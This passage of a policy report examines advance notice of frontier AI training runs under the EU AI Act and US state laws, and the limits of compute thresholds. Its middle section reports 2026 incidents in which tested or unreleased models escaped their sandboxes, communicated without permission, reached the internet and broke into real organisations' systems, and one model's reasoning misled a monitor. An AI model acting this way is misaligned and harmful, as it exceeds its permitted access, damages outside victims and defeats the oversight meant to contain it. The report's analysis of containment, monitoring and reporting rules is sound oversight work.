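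*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties under the Act, including the duty to notify. They have to show in some other way that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and the Commission has warned that it may ask them more questions.

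### What has happened since August 2025

The Commission expected any company that, on 2 August 2025, was training or planning to train a systemic-risk model for the EU market to notify it within two weeks. The duty therefore covered models already in training, but the Commission couldn't fine companies for ignoring it until a year later. It promised that, during that year, it would treat companies that had signed the Code but hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

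The number of notices the Commission has received is not public. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies usually notify before training, during it or just before release, or whether Anthropic ever notified the Commission of the run that produced Mythos Preview. This is the largest gap in the evidence about the European system. Publishing a monthly count and the average time between notice and release would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether the law gives governments advance warning.

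The threshold also seems to be unchanged. The Commission can change it without a new Act, and its questions and answers state that it must do so when technology requires. The largest clusters can now reach 10^25 FLOP within days, which is an argument for raising the threshold so that officials can concentrate on fewer models. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the smaller of the two 90-day runs from notification. In the larger run, a developer that waited until it crossed the threshold would have until about day 32 to notify, instead of day 16. The threshold is useful as a warning mainly because it is low enough for the biggest runs to cross it almost immediately.

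The European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement began on schedule. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He described supervision before then as very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help reveal late notices, since employees are often the only people outside management who know when a run began.

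Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't mention questions about forthcoming training runs. Some developers received no request about security because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so officials may know more about future models than these topics suggest.

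A company that ignores such a request faces a second one, and then a fine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures apply to models on the market, so they are of little use against a model still in training.

The Commission's legal authority is clearer than its capacity to enforce the law. Soares reported that the AI Office employed 145 people in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, urged it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google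 under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine for a late notice would look minor beside the Google fine, but it would probably fall on an American company too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil-society groups were still pressing EU leaders in late November to support full enforcement.

The AI Office is now looking at a way to learn more between the notice and the Model Report. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* uses the term for evaluations in which independent evaluators get extended, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should see models used only internally and get "pre-notice about new training methods". An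 evaluator with that access could notice a dangerous skill during training, and would also know about a large round of post-training that required no new notice.

So far this is a request for ideas. The AI Office hasn't decided who would qualify, how long evaluators would stay or what a developer could remove from their reports. The invitation also leaves open whether evaluators would have to tell the AI Office about an urgent danger before publishing anything, which would determine whether the arrangement gave a government any warning. Martino Lena noted that Hungary has proposed a more direct route, which is to put the EU's own safety teams inside the companies.

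## Unreleased models: the incidents of 2026 and state laws on internal use

Between January and September 2026, AI models in training or testing at four American companies got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the most serious incident. These incidents are the best evidence so far about the period before release. They also show the limits of advance notice, because a government that knew about the training runs would still have known little about the danger.

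### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May and June OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one of them, Internal Model 1, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents, each with its own task. In many of the exercises the agents weren't supposed to have internet access or communicate with one another, but they found ways round both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

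OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its cyber tests, and within days the agents were online again. Some were stuck on hacking exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and they searched for the answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was then putting on general sale, played a smaller part.

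| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First unauthorised message from one agent to others | −60 |
| 26 May | First unauthorised internet access | −46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation into a related problem | −6 |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring detects the activity | 8 |
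| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |

It isn't clear when any government learned of the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the date of that contact isn't public. Officials who relied on the news learned of the attack five days after the breach and of its source ten days after the breach.

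OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that the main model was a research prototype "never intended for public release", so no pre-release test, including the American review of June 2026, would have examined it. Only OpenAI had a usable warning 46 days before the breach.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests came from Irregular, the security firm that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

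In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but continued the attack. In the second, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from different points, however, the model usually continued the attack.

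Anthropic started the review on 23 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's July account mentions no contact with a government. In August it found a fourth case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* made this public on 18 September. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for not disclosing the incident for months. Meta announced its own incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a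 configuration error. Meta didn't name the model, but it was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

| Developer and date | Model | Who was affected | Developer learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | First signs in late May, breach on 19–20 July | 21 July |
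| Anthropic, January | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | August | September |
| Anthropic, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Three organisations | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google, May | Gemini, release status not disclosed | Three companies | Not disclosed | 18 September |
| Meta, date not disclosed | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | One company | Not disclosed | 5 August |

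All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests that the company routinely runs before release, so most of these break-ins happened during pre-release testing. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Government testers would also have needed to think of such an exercise to foresee the break-ins.

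In one case, a government learned of an incident before the developer did. UK AISI detected the unauthorised actions in its July tests on 28 July and contained them within about an hour. OpenAI learned on 3 August that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026). The institute knew six days earlier because it was running the test. Both models were already available to at least some customers. An institute that tested models months earlier might get similar warnings about unreleased ones, but it would also be running the riskiest versions of those models on its own machines.

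Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had warned several US agencies that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites in the summer. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that the agents had reached no private information. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a little-used German wiki in the spring. Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode probably fell short of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The filing is a rare confirmed case of a company formally reporting such behaviour to a regulator, but neither OpenAI nor the European Commission will say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it served as a warning.

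### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has interrupted its work on new models several times. In July it disclosed that it had suspended internal use of an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted material online. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

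The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October with the live internet blocked. The company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

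The company made these decisions itself, and no government is known to have ordered them. Such pauses make the dates in an advance notice unreliable. A government that had planned around a notified finishing date in August would have needed an update. A company that stops its most expensive work for two weeks has also probably seen something that officials would like to know about, and no law described so far clearly requires it to tell them.

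### What notice of the run would have added

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting of large training runs. If that rule had been in force, Internal Model 1 had been large enough to count, and OpenAI had planned the run well ahead, officials would have known of it by 15 April at the latest, 87 days before the breach. They would have learned that OpenAI was about to train a model roughly the size of one it was about to sell, which would have given them no reason to contact Hugging Face. If OpenAI had built the research model on an existing pre-training run, it might not have had a new run to report at all. In Europe, the exclusion for research models could also have left OpenAI with nothing to report.

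Follow-up questions might have helped, but the ones in Biden's order were about how companies protected training from sophisticated outside attackers, whereas in July 2026 the problem was a model getting out. An official would have had to ask whether the agents could reach the internet, who was watching them and what would happen if someone raised an alarm.

Advance notice of training runs would have had one modest use. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, an official with a list of current runs could have telephoned each developer that day. OpenAI made the connection itself on 20 July, so the calls might have saved up to four days.

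Advance notice of a training run would have helped even less with the tests that Irregular built. Those tests left open a connection that should have been closed, and the same fault recurred in tests of several companies' models. If one company had found it early and reported it, a regulator could have warned the others. But Anthropic's first case happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August. Requiring companies to report the problems they discover achieves little unless they are also required to look for them.

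Rules on containment address the problem more directly. They could require a developer to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the agents while they work, and stop them if nobody can explain an alarm. OpenAI now does much of this voluntarily. It requires monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and its staff are expected to halt the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity it covers, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to cut back on it.

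There is some evidence that such measures work. OpenAI calculated in hindsight that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had used this incident to improve those monitors. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. OpenAI's September incident happened after it had tightened its controls. The company had wrongly assumed in its written safety argument that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

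Even so, the September case suggests how notice and containment rules could work together. Written safety arguments like the ones OpenAI wants to make mandatory give an inspector specific claims to check, and with notice the inspector knows when and where to check them. Neither is much use alone, because a regulator can't inspect a model it doesn't know about and has nothing to enforce if all it has is a list of runs. In a letter to Meta in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Some proposals would go further and delay internal use until someone has checked the model.

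### California's SB 53

Congress hasn't passed such rules, but three states have laws that cover part of this period. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments of the model and any part outside evaluators played in them. Because the developer can publish this report on launch day, the state may get no more warning than the public.

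The developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Under California's *SB 53*, developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law.

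This is the closest any American law now comes to providing regular information about unreleased models. Its weakness is that it covers "any" assessment a developer has made, so a developer that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments encourages companies to skip them or do them less thoroughly, unless the law sets a minimum standard. It is also debatable whether a model that is only being trained and tested, as Internal Model 1 was, counts as being in "internal use".

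Whether a summary gives warning in time also depends on the filing schedule. If OpenAI had filed one on 30 June, 11 days before the breach, it could have described what its team saw in late May. If it had filed on 15 May, the next summary would have been due on 15 August, five weeks after the breach.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. These deadlines would be short enough to be useful if the definition of an incident were broader. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk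 of catastrophe.

Mission Local reported that the state said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the threshold. KQED attributed this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, so they thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion. They thought the larger obstacle was the requirement to show a higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Their reading fits the statute's wording better, and it implies that the same gap would remain for a breach outside any evaluation.

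They also identified a logical flaw in the definition. Reports are supposed to prompt an investigation, but often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until someone has investigated. They want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous skills or failed safeguards. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and a full account afterwards.

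Under that wider definition, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access within 15 days. Its team noticed the access in late May, so the report would have been due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the breach. California officials might not have understood the report any better than OpenAI's managers did. But someone at the company would have had to write it, and the managers would probably have learned what the team had seen.

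OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, also calls on the state to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. The report defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. It describes this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but the July breach provided the kind of evidence the law was meant to gather, and the public learned of it because two companies chose to publish it.

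The summaries on internal use that California receives may also not reach the federal government. Under the law's text on Counsel Stack, the state may pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that passage doesn't mention the summaries, which are the documents most likely to describe a dangerous model before its release. A state emergency office has little capacity of its own to judge a threat to national security, so a warning that can't reach the federal government loses much of its value.

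### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach, and both take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena found that the two laws define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so the laws probably wouldn't cover another breach like Hugging Face's either.

New York is stricter on timing. Large developers there will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). If the definition of a critical incident had covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May, the company would have had to report it to the state by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the breach.

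An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find a fault that the company had overlooked, such as an open internet connection in a test, but an annual audit might come long after the damage. Arnold and Llerena criticised restrictions on what states may do with companies' internal-use assessments, and gave the example of important findings "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

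None of the three laws appears to require notice before training, though California's SB 53 comes close. It counts a company as a frontier developer once the company starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The company therefore has to know on the first day of training that the law applies to it, but it doesn't have to tell the state.

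## What a compute threshold catches and misses

The 2023 US executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 all use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Governments mainly care about what a model can do, and compute is only an indirect sign of that. If it is a poor sign, officials will get notices about harmless models and none about some dangerous ones.

### The case for compute

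Advance notice needs a trigger that a developer can check before training. Dangerous skills would be a more direct trigger than compute, but developers often discover a model's skills only after training it, or even after releasing it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the fullest case that compute is the best available trigger. A developer can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the run, so nobody passes a high threshold by accident. Assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, they estimate that the compute for one run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, which also keeps most university groups out of scope. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing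 the model or its data. A developer who cuts compute to evade the threshold, without improving its methods, gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a developer can make a model do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying skill.

Heim and Koessler's argument that compute tracks danger has three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text. Lower loss usually comes with more skill, and more skill usually brings more risk. Researchers have measured the first relationship many times and call the resulting formulas scaling laws. The other two relationships are looser, so they described compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk. They wanted governments to use it only to pick out models for closer examination, and to decide on safeguards after evaluating those models.

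*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommend using compute only as a first filter. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. The proxy was easy to defend in the GPT-4 era, when Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observed that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

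### Models that did better than their compute suggested

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score from a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. She also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

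That last complaint still seems fair. The comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they are mostly between parameter counts, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as one with 180 billion parameters trained on 0.7 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI ran a better test while trying to estimate the compute of models whose developers kept the figure secret. It took models with known compute and fitted a curve relating compute to scores on each of several standard benchmarks. It then left out one model at a time and estimated that model's compute from its scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

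| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Compute its scores implied (FLOP) | Implied ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

The EU's threshold misses Qwen-2.5 72B, which used less compute than the threshold but had scores typical of a model above it. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of 2.2 equals about 7 months of growth, and a factor of 5 about 14 months. Errors of this size are tolerable in a filter, but far too large for an official trying to predict when models will gain a particular skill.

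The test's design also favored compute as a predictor of scores. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models that used compute at least as efficiently as the Llama-3 family. It left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to compute differently. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of a capable model that a compute threshold would have missed. The Chinese company built it by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 scored 39.2% on a hard mathematics competition and R1 scored 79.8%, slightly ahead of the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1.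 Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose compute it estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times V3's, which would put o1 over the threshold.

Compute figures can rank models in the wrong order of capability, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-5, but outside analysts concluded in 2025 that it had probably used less. On a standard test of repairing real software, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 38% for GPT-4.5. Both models were over the EU threshold, so both would have been noticed, but an official who had only the two compute figures would probably have worried more about GPT-4.5, which did worse on the test.

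### Why the relationship keeps moving

Better algorithms explain part of this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a skill that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have dropped below the EU threshold in late 2025 and would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP today. The rate surely differs between skills, but a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models each year.

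Reinforcement learning and other post-training make models more capable with relatively little compute. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can match the effect of multiplying pre-training compute by 5 to 20. They still recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the fine-tuning they knew of usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and 14% in the largest case apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring every version would be impractical. The case for counting only pre-training has since weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation during use have become more important.

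Heim and Koessler argued more convincingly that the best-funded developers would apply the same improvements to bigger models. Small models would get better but would be unlikely to "leapfrog" models with orders of magnitude more compute. R1 suggests this holds only once everyone has the method. It roughly matched o1 on mathematics, but overtook GPT-4.5's predecessors, including models with ten times its compute that hadn't had the same kind of training. Compute is least informative just after somebody finds a new method, when a government most needs a warning.

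A third cause is the computation a model uses while answering. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best one, without further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. However, early attempts to scale up this way soon stopped helping, and a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, though the paper also reproduces a chart in which results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. Such a threshold would be hard to write because the total depends on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know before training.

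Finally, a threshold can miss distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get comparable ability while staying under a threshold. The Commission doesn't count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total. This matters little when one company trains both models, since it should already have sent a notice for the larger one, but it matters more when a company unknown to regulators trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

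### Forecasting a dangerous skill

An official who knows how much compute went into training a model still has to guess whether it can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. Hooker pointed out that scaling laws reliably predict only loss, and many rest on fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other skills have improved erratically. Heim and Koessler replied that some sudden jumps in skill come from the way people measure it. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that steadily gets closer will appear to gain the skill suddenly. They still considered forecasts of dangerous skills highly unreliable because the forecasters disagreed so much.

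Claude Mythos Preview illustrates both points. On average, it got only moderately further than Claude Opus 4.6 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which someone following that measure might have roughly expected. But Opus 4.6 had almost never exploited flaws in Firefox, and a forecaster who extrapolated from that would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview's ability to do so.

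Even on the smoother measures, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend in cyber ability that the institute had estimated in February 2026 from earlier models' results, not from compute. Anthropic has not published the compute for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't check whether a forecast based on compute would have done better. Neither Hooker nor Heim and Koessler gave an error size for cyber or biological forecasts, and the factor of 2.2 from general tests is probably too optimistic for either.

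Compute thresholds are even harder to apply to biological models. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, as Heim and Koessler noted, and depend much more on the quality of their data. There is little published evidence on how their abilities grow with scale. Hooker reported that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the 2023 American order's lower threshold for biological models by a factor of six without posing a clearly different risk from earlier models. The threshold could also miss models with biological skills, since a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data just under half of the total. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, could already work with biological sequences although most of its training data was not biological.

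### How many models exceed the thresholds

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and 2 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI's list has since reached 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that Epoch couldn't confidently place above or below that threshold. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the true number is now higher.

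Kumar and Manning projected the industry's total compute, assumed a share of it would go to training, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. If growth towards those totals has been steady, there are now about 60 models above 10^25 and 10 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. A fair guess for December 2026 is therefore about 60 models above 10^25 and between 10 and 30 above 10^26.

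These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for eight of the 33 models on its list. It included GPT-4.1, for example, because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. For several others, it worked backwards from test scores. Citing the list as proof that capable models use a lot of compute would therefore be partly circular. The counts also leave out unannounced models, including the ones a government would most like to know about.

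Most of the 33 models above the 10^25 threshold would be false alarms if the aim was to find models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. No model on the list, which dates from 2025, had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first to do so. The list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo. A regulator watching for biological risks or other misuse might still count some of the alarms as useful.

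How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the developer then has to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on this ground, accepting that a rule preventing a company from releasing a model would need careful cost-benefit analysis but arguing that a duty to register has little downside and shows the government much more of what developers are building. But the EU uses the same threshold for notice and for its much heavier duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. Developers therefore have reason to ask for a higher threshold, which would also reduce advance notice.

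Officials' time is also limited. On Epoch AI's median projection, the number of models above 10^26 would rise from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030, an average of more than one new model a week. Officials could skim that many short notices, but they couldn't ask detailed questions about each one. The rule that Biden's Commerce Department proposed would have required American officials to ask such questions.

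### What slips through

Governments worry more about the models a threshold misses, because the first sign of one may be its release or its use in an attack. Some of these models are small and efficient, like R1. Others are narrow, like ESM3, a protein model that used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, though designation would usually come too late to serve as advance notice.

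Foreign developers are a separate problem, because measuring compute better doesn't help if the law doesn't apply to them. Epoch AI's list includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25. All three exceed the EU threshold, but the proposed American rule would have exempted foreign companies training abroad, whatever the size of the run. Kumar and Manning noted that European rules don't cover models that companies train and offer only elsewhere. Governments may still learn of such runs without a notice, through chip sales, satellite images or spies.

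People can also modify open-weight models with far less compute than any threshold. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed could do 1% of that in 11 days. Under the EU's one-third rule, an outside company modifying the model would have to send a notice only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over 30 times as much. Removing the model's safeguards or training it to write attack software would take far less than that.

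A developer can also build a stronger model out of parts of old ones. *Beyond Training* repeats a list of four ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model runs. A company may reuse a good model without intending to evade the threshold, because doing so is cheaper than starting again.

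### Changing the threshold or adding others

Governments can update the threshold, but there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. Heim and Koessler explained that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps catching the same level of ability. Better algorithms are also a reason to raise it, because more small companies can now afford a run of any given size and would have to do the paperwork. Governments might also raise it if better understanding shows that models just above the threshold are harmless. The thresholds in proposals for international agreements vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that name a threshold would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. It counts licensing thresholds separately.

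A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered one set at a tenth of the largest run so far, and expected it to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The largest model on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only 6 of the 25 models with compute estimates reach that level. GPT-4 and GPT-4o would drop out, which seems sensible, but R1 would be even further below the threshold. Scaling a threshold with the largest run controls the number of false alarms but makes misses more likely.

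Counting every stage of training, as the EU does, closes one gap. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* goes further and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. A separate post-training threshold would make sense for advance notice too, because adding the stages together would not have caught R1, whose total was far below 10^25 FLOP.

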